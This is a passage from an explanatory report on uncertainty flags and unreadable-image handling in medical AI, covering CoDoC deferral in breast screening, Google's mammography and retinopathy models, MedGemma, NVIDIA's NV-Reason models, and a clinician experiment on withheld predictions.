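Whether that is a good trade depends on a weight, λ, that the developer sets between 0 and 1. CoDoC defers the band if λ × 2.8 exceeds (1 − λ) × 0.12. At scores near zero, clinicians might find no cancers and still recall a few healthy women, so deferring would only do harm. CoDoC makes the same comparison at every score to find the range in which cases go to clinicians.

When the training data contain few cancers, the counts in each band vary widely by chance, and many different cut-offs fit the past cases equally well. CoDoC first smooths the counts across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues compared this with Leibig and colleagues' method, which searches for a pair of cut-offs. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on new cases when the training set was small.

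Like any other rule based on the score alone, CoDoC can't catch confident mistakes, such as a cancer that scores near zero, and won't refer them to a clinician.

### What CoDoC achieved on past cases

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The table shows the model, the human readers, and three of the settings that Dvijotham and colleagues tried.

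| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First human reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

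The best-known result is in the first CoDoC row. Dvijotham and colleagues report that, compared with double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians, at an equivalent rate of cancer detection. The workload figure follows from a fall in human reads from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The 25% is harder to reproduce, because a rise in specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% lowers false positives from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a drop of about a fifth. Total recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

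Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the reduction as coming "without missing any true positives". CoDoC and double reading found about the same number of cancers, but CoDoC could have missed some that double reading found and found others that double reading missed.

The last row offers the largest saving, with only 0.15 human reads per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues call its accuracy superior to double reading. Its specificity was higher, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means detecting about 13 fewer of the 414 women with cancer. The analysis allowed a margin of five points before counting a result as worse, which a screening programme might not accept.

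Results on other datasets were mixed. At NYU Langone Health in New York, CoDoC, paired with another developer's model, matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and more than halved the reading workload. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the systems but gave no significant gain for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on the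 two systems working alone.

That negative result is useful to a buyer because deferral helps only if clinicians outperform the model on cases the score can identify. A hospital can check this on its past cases before changing anything. Dvijotham and colleagues add that where no such cases exist, radiologists who review the model's work for quality would be least likely to find its errors.

CoDoC also adapted to a new site. Google's mammography model did worse at a US community screening centre than on its original data. After training on cases from that centre, CoDoC deferred more often where the model had become less reliable, and it outperformed both the model and the single radiologist there. As few as 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. Those cases need known outcomes, though, which a hospital won't have for some time after installing a new scanner.

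In the English data, CoDoC deferred more women over 70 to clinicians, although it had no information about age. The model had given too many false alarms in that group, and CoDoC recovered much of the lost performance using only the model's scores. It still did not outperform the human reader for these women.

All these results come from historical data. As in the Dutch and German simulations, the researchers assumed that clinicians would make the same decision on each deferred case as they had originally. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work theoretical and acknowledge that hospitals and manufacturers will have to find out how clinicians behave when they use such a system.

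### Google's mammography model and the shift in its data

Google's mammography model, now at version 1.2, gives a decision for each breast and one for the woman overall. The boxes it draws mark findings, and Kelly and colleagues describe no uncertainty output. The model also gives no reason for a recall, although the national screening software required staff to enter one.

A model can correctly recommend recall but mark the wrong area of the image. Kelly and colleagues studied interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one. The model recommended recall for 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer. Among those correct recalls, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the exact lesion in 58.1%. A reader who checked only the marked area would often see healthy tissue and could reasonably reject a correct recall.

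The evaluation on 115,973 past mammograms is strong evidence of how accurate the model is on its own. It covered five UK services with different equipment and working practices, and the long follow-up revealed cancers that the original readers had missed. The model did especially well on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for comparison. It recalled 7.1% of them, while the first human reader recalled 11.8%. But the study left out most women who had not returned for another screen, because nobody could confirm they were free of cancer, and this may have excluded some of the people screening serves worst.

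The live trial at 12 London sites showed that a model can keep its accuracy and still produce far too many flags. The model at first recalled more than twice as many women as the first human readers did, so the team raised the operating point. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the model was still ranking suspicious breasts above normal ones. But the range of scores had changed, and an operating point chosen from the old scores was too low for the new ones.

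The team had chosen the starting operating point using mammograms from 2016 and used it in late 2023, after services had replaced machines. In the retrospective data, the model recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer one. The human readers had also begun recalling fewer healthy women.

Flags on individual cases did not reveal this problem, because a mammogram from a newer machine could pass every automatic check. The researchers noticed it by counting recalls. They could not wait for accuracy figures, because even the whole trial of 9,266 women included only 73 screen-detected cancers.

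Counting recalls is quick but gives only a rough guide, because the recall rate also changes with the mix of women screened, and it varied a lot from week to week. The team wanted the model's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above that of the first human readers. After the adjustment, the model met that target at one service, but at the other it still recalled about twice as many women as the first human readers.

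Kelly and colleagues also estimated how much reading people would have to do if the model replaced the second reader. Ordinary screening reads would fall by 46.4%, but arbitration reads would rise by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. An arbitration read takes an average of 132 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for an ordinary one, so the estimated saving in total reading time was only 32.1%.

The London trial did not test how clinicians respond to the output. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) cites Warren and colleagues' arbitration study for that, but the only flags that study had to test were those marking findings.

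### MedGemma and confidence stated in words

MedGemma is Google's family of open medical models, which developers can download and adapt. The versions that handle images are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and write an answer. MedGemma has no fixed display, so clinicians would see whatever interface the developer builds.

*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the newest version on 3 December 2026 as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Google trained it to interpret electronic health records and medical literature.

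Google warns on its overview page for MedGemma 1 and 1.5 that the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" and tells developers to validate it for each intended use. The page doesn't mention an uncertainty measure, which leaves developers to build and test one themselves.

One way to build an uncertainty flag is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, much as Monte Carlo dropout does with scores. This requires some randomness in how the model chooses its words. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes evaluations with temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, at zero. At that setting, the model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated runs should give the same answer, and their agreement would not show that the model was certain. A developer who wanted to use disagreement as an uncertainty flag would have to raise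 the temperature and measure accuracy again.

Another way is to have the model state its confidence as part of the answer. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) presents a method for improving such statements and tries it with MedGemma on three sets of questions about medical images. The stated confidence followed the difficulty of the set:

| Question set | Correct answers | Stated confidence | Separation of right from wrong answers |
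|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 81% | High | Good |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | Moderate | Good |
| MedXpertQA | 23% | Low | Poor |

The model's low confidence on the hardest set was appropriate overall, because it was close to guessing. But its confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, so it would not help a clinician decide which answers to check. A hospital could only conclude that it should not use the model for such questions. The result was also obtained with the new method, and MedGemma as downloaded may do worse.

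The wrong answers in that study could sound well founded. One image showed fluid in soft tissue, but the answer described a round, well-defined area with increased signal and called it characteristic of an enlarged lymph node. The wording gave no sign of the error, so a clinician would have to look at the image to discover it.

A model can also hedge too much. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested several models on photographs of wounds. MedGemma often gave answers so vague and cautious that they contained no usable decision, and these earned no points under the strict marking scheme. Some of its long answers contradicted themselves. If nearly every answer contains a hedge, a clinician can't use the hedges to identify which cases need another look.

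### NVIDIA's NV-Reason models

NVIDIA has gone further in including uncertainty in its model's output. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes NV-Reason-CXR, which writes one or two pages about an X-ray. It goes through the image region by region, mentions alternative diagnoses and ends with a list of abnormalities. Users can also request a structured report to copy into the patient's record.

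Unlike an uncertainty value such as 0.57, a written comment can show a colleague what the doubt is about and which question another test should answer. In one of the human examples behind the model, a radiologist remarked that fluid around the heart might be making it look larger, but that a chest X-ray could not easily confirm this.

NV-Reason-CXR learned its cautious wording from its training data. Radiologists recorded their thoughts aloud as they read X-rays and were encouraged to say when they were unsure. This produced only 100 annotated cases, too few to train on alone, so the team had a language model rewrite about 100,000 ordinary hospital reports in the same style. That language model worked from the report text and the human examples, and Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge that the longer versions could include mild speculation. Some of the hedges the model learned to imitate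 may therefore reflect the style of the examples more than any difficulty in the image.

In the second stage of training, the model received a reward for each answer. The main part was the overlap between its list of abnormalities and the correct list, which is the number of findings on both lists divided by the number of different findings across the two. If the patient had an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and the model listed an enlarged heart and pneumonia, the overlap would be one finding out of three. The rest of the reward depended on the answer's format and discouraged short answers.

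None of this rewarded the model for expressing uncertainty when it was warranted. The reward treated each finding as either listed or not, so if the model wrote that pneumonia was "possible" and then listed it, the reward was the same as if it had written that pneumonia was certain. Buyers therefore have good reason to test whether the model's hedges are informative.

### What the radiologists thought, and what the accuracy tests measured

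The evidence on NV-Reason-CXR's wording comes from a survey of two radiologists who each read 10 cases. They first wrote a report without AI, then saw the model's list of abnormalities, and finally saw its full reasoning and structured report. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of about 4.6 to the statement that uncertainty and limitations were "explicitly stated when appropriate".

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, repeated much of this with a newer model for chest and abdominal CT. Two radiologists again read 10 cases, and their average score for the same statement was 4.60. They always gave the maximum score to the statement that they would re-examine the scan if the AI disagreed with them.

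These are favourable opinions from very few people. A promise to re-examine a scan is also weaker evidence than a record of someone doing it. The same radiologists gave an average rating of 4.95 to the statement that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, but a radiologist misled by the model might not know it.

The radiologists always read each case without AI first, then read it again with AI after a short distraction. In the CT survey, average time fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes, but some of that saving could come from remembering the scan. Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describe the results as readers' perceptions, and want larger studies of calibration and safety.

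The accuracy tests were separate, and they used far more images. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + missed findings)

Myronenko and colleagues tested NV-Reason-CXR on 518 chest X-rays from a collection outside the training data and found an average F1 of 60% across 14 categories. F1 varied widely by category. It was 71.1% for fluid around the lungs, 57.1% for a collapsed lung and 20% for fractures. An F1 of 20% means that the model made eight errors, either false alarms or misses, for every fracture it correctly reported.

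The CT model had an average F1 of 0.61 for 18 abnormalities on 3,002 chest scans, twice the 0.30 that the NVIDIA team measured for MedGemma 1.5. The CT model's results again varied by condition on a separate set of patients from the US National Institutes of Health, with an F1 of 0.92 for fluid around the lungs but only 0.28 for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill quickly. The embolism figure is imprecise because there were only 43 positive cases.

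Neither set of results shows whether the model is wrong more often when it hedges. In the X-ray test, the researchers scored only the final list, not the reasoning text. To test whether hedging works as an uncertainty flag, someone would have to mark every hedged finding and compare the error rates for hedged and unhedged findings. This comparison would matter most for conditions such as fractures and embolism, where the model is often wrong. A buyer should request the same comparison for a numerical flag.

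The CT model can also produce a probability for each finding. For one test, Myronenko and colleagues turned off the written reasoning, asked whether a finding was present, and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The resulting probabilities had an average AUC of 0.87. A developer could calculate entropy from them and set a cut-off. But the written explanation comes from a different mode, so a radiologist might read a confident paragraph about a finding whose probability was close to a half.

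Myronenko and colleagues also warn that the model's written reasoning gives a clinician something to review but does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. The text may give a sensible reason for doubt that played no part in the calculation.

Both models can also refuse unsuitable images, which acts as a simple input flag. The training for NV-Reason-CXR included photographs and other kinds of scan, paired with a standard reply that the model specialises in chest X-rays. The CT model's training added scans of the wrong part of the body. These examples help guard against accidental uploads, although the X-ray team says its set was not comprehensive. A valid CT scan that the software crops badly is a harder case, because the CT model processes one region at a time and cannot report a finding outside the crop.

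### The systems against the chain from flag to decision

The table shows the evidence for each system at each of the four steps from an uncertainty flag to a better decision. Google's mammography model flags only findings, so its entries show where that sequence stops.

| System | Does the flag mark the model's errors? | Does the clinician see it? | Does the clinician look again? | Is the decision better? |
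|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Deferral helped in breast screening and for three of five tuberculosis systems, on past cases | No need, because the case goes straight to a clinician | Yes, by design, without the model's output | Estimated from old decisions |
| Google mammography v1.2 | No uncertainty flag described | Nothing to see | Studied for finding flags only | Studied for finding flags only |
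| MedGemma 1 and 1.5 | Stated confidence worked on two of three question sets, with an added method | Depends on the developer's product | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
| NV-Reason-CXR and NV-Reason-CT | Two radiologists per survey rated the wording highly; no comparison with errors | Yes, in the surveys | Radiologists said they would if the AI disagreed | Radiologists' opinion only |

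## How systems handle missing or unreadable images, and what clinic staff do next

A model can estimate uncertainty only for images it receives in usable form. Input flags mark the images that are missing or unreadable. Much of the evidence on what staff do next comes from diabetic eye screening, where a nurse or technician takes the photographs and often no eye doctor is on site.

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody finds it early. A Google model grades it from photographs. According to Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings*, the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings, and partner companies in India and Thailand aim to provide 6 million over ten years. In 2018, IDx-DR, a system from the US company Digital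 Diagnostics, became the first of its kind to get FDA clearance.

### Three checks on the input

Eligibility rules set out what a model accepts. Google's mammography model, for example, needs four standard views. In Warren and colleagues' study, the model's eligibility rules excluded 8.7% of women, who would still need two human readers. Replacing one reader with the model therefore cut the number of screening reads by 46% rather than 50%. The excluded women did not differ significantly from the others in age, ethnicity, deprivation or type of X-ray machine, so the extra human reading did not fall mainly on one group.

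Software can count views, but staff have to apply rules that depend on a patient's medical history, which a photograph can't confirm. At the Californian clinics studied in *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023), staff offered IDx-DR only to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no eye examination for it in the past year.

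The system then checks whether each image is good enough to diagnose from. Google's retinal system uses a separate model for this, with its own threshold. A strict threshold keeps poor photographs away from the diagnostic model, which makes its results more accurate but leaves more patients without a result. IDx-DR takes four photographs per patient and rejects all four if one is too poor.

Products differ in which images they reject. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, IDx-DR rejected the images of 84 patients. A second product, RetCAD, then rejected the images of 21 patients that IDx-DR had accepted, and human graders rejected those of two more patients.

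The last check compares the image with the model's training data, using the out-of-distribution methods described earlier. A hospital might want this check for a model like Google's mammography model, because only 0.9% of its training images came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in NHS breast screening. The exclusion rules did not cover the manufacturer, so the model read Siemens images like any others. With the model as second reader, screening found about two fewer of the 35 cancers on those images than two human readers did. That difference could easily be chance, and a detector that flagged every Siemens image would have sent about one woman in ten at one of the two centres back to double reading.

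### What can pass all three

A rule can flag a missing item only if the developer decided that the model needs it. Google's mammography model does not analyse earlier mammograms, so no flag appears when they are missing. Human readers do use them, sometimes as a reason to dismiss what the model has marked. When Warren and colleagues asked readers where they thought the model was unreliable, 12 of the 21 who replied mentioned women with earlier images. Similarly, if a woman has told the radiographer about a lump, a model that receives only the four images can't take this clinical history into account, and no input flag will appear.

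A sharp photograph can also miss the disease. In one of Dow and colleagues' cases, the bleeding was outside the area the camera covered, and neither IDx-DR nor the specialists who read the photographs found it. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, compared the system with full eye examinations at a German diabetes hospital. IDx-DR graded the disease too mildly in 26 patients, and an ophthalmologist who read the same photographs did the same in 88.5% of those cases. Correcting most of these errors would have required evidence other than the photographs.

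An ordinary classifier cannot run without an image, but a model that takes both images and text and writes its answer can respond to the request alone. If an upload fails and the request mentions a chest X-ray and a three-week cough, the model may write a plausible report on an X-ray it never received. It may also invent a comparison with an earlier image. Radiologists' reports often include such comparisons, so a model trained on them can learn to write "unchanged" when it has nothing to compare.

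NVIDIA trained its chest X-ray model to reject the wrong kind of image, but that doesn't show what the model does when it receives no image. A buyer can test this by sending ordinary requests with the image removed, then with one view removed, and counting how often the output mentions what is missing. Ordinary software that blocks the request until every expected file has arrived is a simpler safeguard, and it doesn't depend on the model detecting a missing file.

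### Who is right about an unreadable photograph

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared Google's model with human graders on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The graders were the programme's own ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. Of 29,943 images, 4,595 (15.3%) were rated ungradable for retinopathy by the grader, the model or both.

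A panel then reviewed a sample of the images on which the grader and the model disagreed about quality. The panel sided with the model 70.9% of the time and with the grader 29.0%. This is decent evidence that the model judged quality better than the graders did on disputed images, but it doesn't cover images on which both were wrong. The panel agreed with each side about equally often on whether an image was good enough to assess macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

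Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that excluding ungradable images may have made the model look more accurate. They also want to know how much disease is in the unreadable images that the model accepts and grades as healthy or nearly healthy. Missing disease this way is the most dangerous failure of a quality check, because the patient goes home with a normal result and nobody has a reason to look again.

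Even among images that passed the quality check, the model's specificity was much lower than the human graders' when its highest score for an image was below 0.7. A system therefore needs an uncertainty flag as well as an input flag, since a clear photograph can still be hard to grade.

### What happened in 11 Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied how nurses used Google's model with patients. They regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch screenings and interview the nurses.

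Before clinics used the model, a nurse looked at each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist, usually elsewhere. A specialist therefore saw every photograph, including the poor-quality ones. Nurses emailed normal-looking images in batches that could cover several weeks, and typically got an answer one to two weeks later. Some sent worrying images by instant message to get a faster reply.

The model could in principle give a result within ten minutes if it accepted the image, but it rejected more than a fifth of images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). The developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some images were blurred or had dark areas. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives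 a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate in the accompanying trial.

Under the original protocol, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought the rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing images to get them accepted. Editing is more worrying than retaking, because a brighter image might pass the check without showing any more of the retina. Slow internet connections made every attempt longer, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

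The nurses may have been right about many of those healthy-looking eyes, but their opinion alone would have been a weak safeguard. Most of them told Beede and colleagues that they could recognise retinopathy but not judge its severity. In the Thai validation study, the regional graders found 73% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, with individual graders ranging from 41% to 91%.

During the study, the researchers changed the protocol for images flagged as ungradable. These flags had led straight to an appointment, but eye specialists began to review the images alongside the patient's medical records first, to make sure that a referral was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede reports that the change reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but gives no count of the referrals it avoided or of any disease the reviewers missed.

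Trials can also exclude patients at enrollment because staff can't get readable images of them. The accompanying trial, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), admitted only patients whose eyes staff could photograph. A clinic that screens everyone should expect a higher share of patients without a result than the trial did.

### Ungradable images in India

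In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked how Google's model performed in routine use. They sampled 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites in Tamil Nadu between 2019 and 2023, and had three ophthalmologists grade each one.

Under the clinics' instructions for poor images, staff took up to three photographs of each eye without eye drops. If all of them were ungradable, staff used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. The programme referred any patient with at least one eye that the model classed as ungradable, as it did patients with moderate or worse retinopathy or macular oedema.

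The model classified 20.9% of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. Even if the model rejected every photograph that the ophthalmologists did, at least 351 of its 947 rejections (37%) were images that the ophthalmologists could grade. The sample included only photographs on which the three ophthalmologists reached a consensus, so it probably left out some of the hardest borderline cases.

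Brant and colleagues reported that the model had 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages, but they calculated both figures on gradable photographs only. The model flagged 947 photographs as ungradable, more than the 674 it marked as showing moderate or worse retinopathy. Some patients with ungradable photographs may have had a better one taken after eye drops, so the number referred for this reason could be lower than 947.

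Automatic referral is cautious, and every patient in the sample with severe or proliferative disease received a referral. It is also expensive for patients and eye clinics. Brant and colleagues point out that a hospital could in principle loosen the quality setting, but the model would then read some of the extra images badly.

### Why the rates vary so much

A vendor's ungradable rate may tell a hospital little about what to expect. The trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation allowed eye drops when the first photographs failed, and the system gave a result for 96.1% of patients. Neither Dow and colleagues in California nor Hunfeld and colleagues in Germany used drops, and their rates were far worse:

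| Setting | Eye drops | Without a usable result |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR authorisation trial | If the first photographs failed | 3.9% of patients |
| IDx-DR in California (Dow and colleagues) | No | 36.5% of visits |
| IDx-DR in Germany (Hunfeld and colleagues) | No | 26.1% of patients rejected, and another 10.5% with no photograph |
| Google's model in India (Brant and colleagues) | If the first photographs failed | 20.9% of photographs |

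Small pupils explain much of the problem with unreadable images. In the German study, IDx-DR could analyse images from only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm. Pupils tend to narrow and lenses to cloud with age, and in India the model rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger people. Dilating drops help, but in rare cases they can set off acute glaucoma, a dangerous rise in eye pressure, and some clinics lack the staff or authority to give them.

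Failure rates also depend on who takes the images. One German nurse failed to get any image from 15.8% of patients, and another from 3.3%. A medical student's share of rejected images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, but was 18.8% after a 196-day break. The protocol did not let staff retake images the system had rejected, so the German rates are probably higher than they would be in a clinic that allowed retakes.

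Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, counted ungradable images from the Thai programme by camera. They classed images as ungradable if either of the patient's eyes was. Dividing their counts by the total for each camera gives these rates:

| Camera | Resolution (megapixels) | Images | Ungradable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 2,422 | 42.9% |
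| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 4,016 | 19.3% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 2,239 | 15.4% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 778 | 5.8% |
| Kowa VX 10 α | 12.3 | 846 | 13.9% |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 3,542 | 11.5% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 1,742 | 28.3% |
| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 3,823 | 21.8% |

The camera with the oldest-looking specification had the highest rate of ungradable images, but resolution does not explain the other differences. The table lists two versions of the Kowa Nonmyd 7, and the sharper one had nearly double the rate of ungradable images. Each camera served different patients in different clinics, so the table can't show which camera is best. A hospital should therefore measure its own rate, with its own rooms and staff, before it estimates how many patients will need another appointment.

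### When specialists read what the model rejected

Stanford University's Californian programme offers the most detailed evidence on human review of rejected images. Over 12 months, IDx-DR gave no result for 446 of 1,222 visits, although staff could retake the photographs up to four times. A retina specialist then read the images from 438 of those visits.

The specialist could grade 88.1% of the rejected visits. A panel of specialists reviewed about half of the rejected visits and considered 77.7% of those gradable. Dow and colleagues report in their abstract that the combined workflow gave a result for 95.6% of visits, which matches the single specialist's readings. In the main text they report 91.6%, which matches the panel's.

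Either way, most rejected patients could have avoided a referral caused only by image quality. Human readers have some advantages over a fixed quality check. The reading software at Stanford let them adjust brightness and contrast, and a specialist can often grade an eye when only one of its two photographs is clear. But the published rates show how often specialists were willing to give a grade, not how often the grade was right.

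Other studies suggest that the Stanford result depends heavily on who reads the images. In Germany, ophthalmologists could grade only about one in six of the patients whose images IDx-DR had rejected. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, Grzybowski and colleagues (2022) had three ophthalmologists read images from 495 patients. IDx-DR rejected images from 81 patients whom at least one doctor graded, but from none whom all three graded. It also graded images from 71 patients whose image quality at least one doctor questioned.

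Human readers often disagree about image quality. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, readers called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a study in Kenya, two graders both accepted 30 of the 105 images that a third called ungradable. A hospital that sends rejected images to a specialist should therefore expect the number of avoided referrals to depend on which specialist reads them.

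Dow and colleagues also examined what would happen if a specialist checked IDx-DR's finding flags by reviewing every patient it had marked as having more than mild retinopathy. Among 80 visits with an in-person examination to compare against, the review raised specificity from 60.3% to 98.2% and left sensitivity at 95.5%, which implies that the specialist removed 22 of 23 false alarms without dismissing a correct finding. With only about 22 diseased patients in the comparison, a few wrong dismissals in a larger group would not be surprising.

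Better photographs reduce the need for review. With more staff training, IDx-DR gave a result for over 70% of visits in the programme's second year, up from under two-thirds (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement*).

### Unreadable does not mean healthy

A rejected image can be a sign of a medical problem, since some of the conditions that spoil a photograph, such as cataract, need treatment themselves. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites an estimate that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease.

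The German study found a similar pattern for patients with no photograph. Staff failed to get a full set of images from 10.5% of patients overall, but from 37% of those with severe retinopathy in the left eye. When Hunfeld and colleagues included patients without a result in the accuracy calculation, sensitivity and specificity fell. A screening programme that counts only successful images will tend to overlook patients with severe disease.

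The risk was lower among the Stanford patients whose images neither IDx-DR nor the specialist could read. Doctors examined 36 of these eyes in person, could assess 35, and found more than mild retinopathy in three. This sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a second failure to read the image should lead to an examination, as it did at Stanford.

### Whether staff check the flag

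None of these studies measured how often staff chose to cross-check an input flag. Beede and colleagues observed nurses who retook photographs or referred patients, and the Indian clinics followed fixed rules for both. Retaking an image can solve the problem without anyone having to assess the first one. A referral passes that assessment to someone else and protects patients only if they attend.

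The Stanford study came closest, because specialists went back to the images and reached their own conclusions. The programme had assigned them to do this, and they read images from 438 of the 446 rejected visits. The result shows what an assigned cross-check can achieve, but not how often a busy nurse or doctor would open a rejected image without being told to.

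## What clinicians do when the model says it is unsure

Developers hope that uncertainty flags will lead clinicians to follow the model when it is reliable and their own judgement when it isn't. The two main reasons to doubt this are that clinicians may struggle with the same cases as the model and that they may read "unsure" as "probably normal".

### When the model withholds a prediction

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested deferral on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. About a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and nearly all the rest were doctors. Each worked through nine online cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, the clinicians estimated from 0 to 100 how likely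 it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

Each case in the experiment included a chest X-ray and the patient's history, medications, examination findings and laboratory results. The model gave equal weight to the X-ray and to the patient's records. The participants were mostly hospital physicians, not radiologists, and could have diagnosed some patients without studying the X-ray closely. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how clinicians react when a model defers than of how radiologists reread an image.

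Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two displays. One group of 125 saw the model's scores for all three conditions. The other 134 saw only the reliable scores, with each unreliable one replaced by a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and chose by hand which scores to hide, instead of using a real uncertainty measure. They picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions. About 10% of those 28 were correct, compared with 91% of the rest. Few real flags separate correct from incorrect predictions nearly that well, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond to an almost ideal flag.

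Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on the 107 mostly correct predictions rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw every score and 86% in the group with deferrals. Hiding the bad predictions therefore did not make clinicians less willing to use the good ones. The table shows the results for the other 28.

| | Clinicians alone | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
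| Correct diagnostic decisions | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 points when they saw wrong predictions, and withholding those predictions restored 8 of those points. For treatment decisions, accuracy fell by 11 points, and withholding the predictions restored only 5.

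When the model deferred, clinicians' accuracy barely changed, but they missed more diseases and made fewer false diagnoses. Out of 100 conditions that were present, they missed 39 on their own and 46 when the model deferred. Out of 100 that were absent, they wrongly diagnosed 27 on their own and 21 when the model deferred. Total mistakes therefore went from 66 to 67. It is as if the clinicians wanted more evidence before making a diagnosis when the model deferred.

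Jabbour and colleagues describe the change from 39% to 46% as an 18% increase in missed diagnoses, which was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose significantly, by 35% in relative terms, and unneeded treatments did not fall to offset this.

Everyone did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected any comparison with the "alone" column. Clinicians who saw wrong predictions also missed more conditions than they had at the start (44%), although they never saw a deferral message. The comparison between the two AI groups is stronger because clinicians were randomly assigned to them.

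The experiment measured whether clinicians' decisions were correct, but did not record whether they went back to the X-ray. It was also not designed to show a clinician changing a decision about the same patient. The median time to complete the survey was 19 minutes in one group and 20 in the other, so if the deferral message made clinicians look harder, it added little time.

### How precise a flag has to be before withholding helps

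By the same figures, withholding a correct prediction lowers a clinician's diagnostic accuracy by about 5 percentage points (from 85% to 80%), and withholding a wrong one raises it by about 8 (from 56% to 64%). Withholding flagged predictions therefore improves accuracy overall only if more than roughly 38% of them (5 in 13) are wrong.

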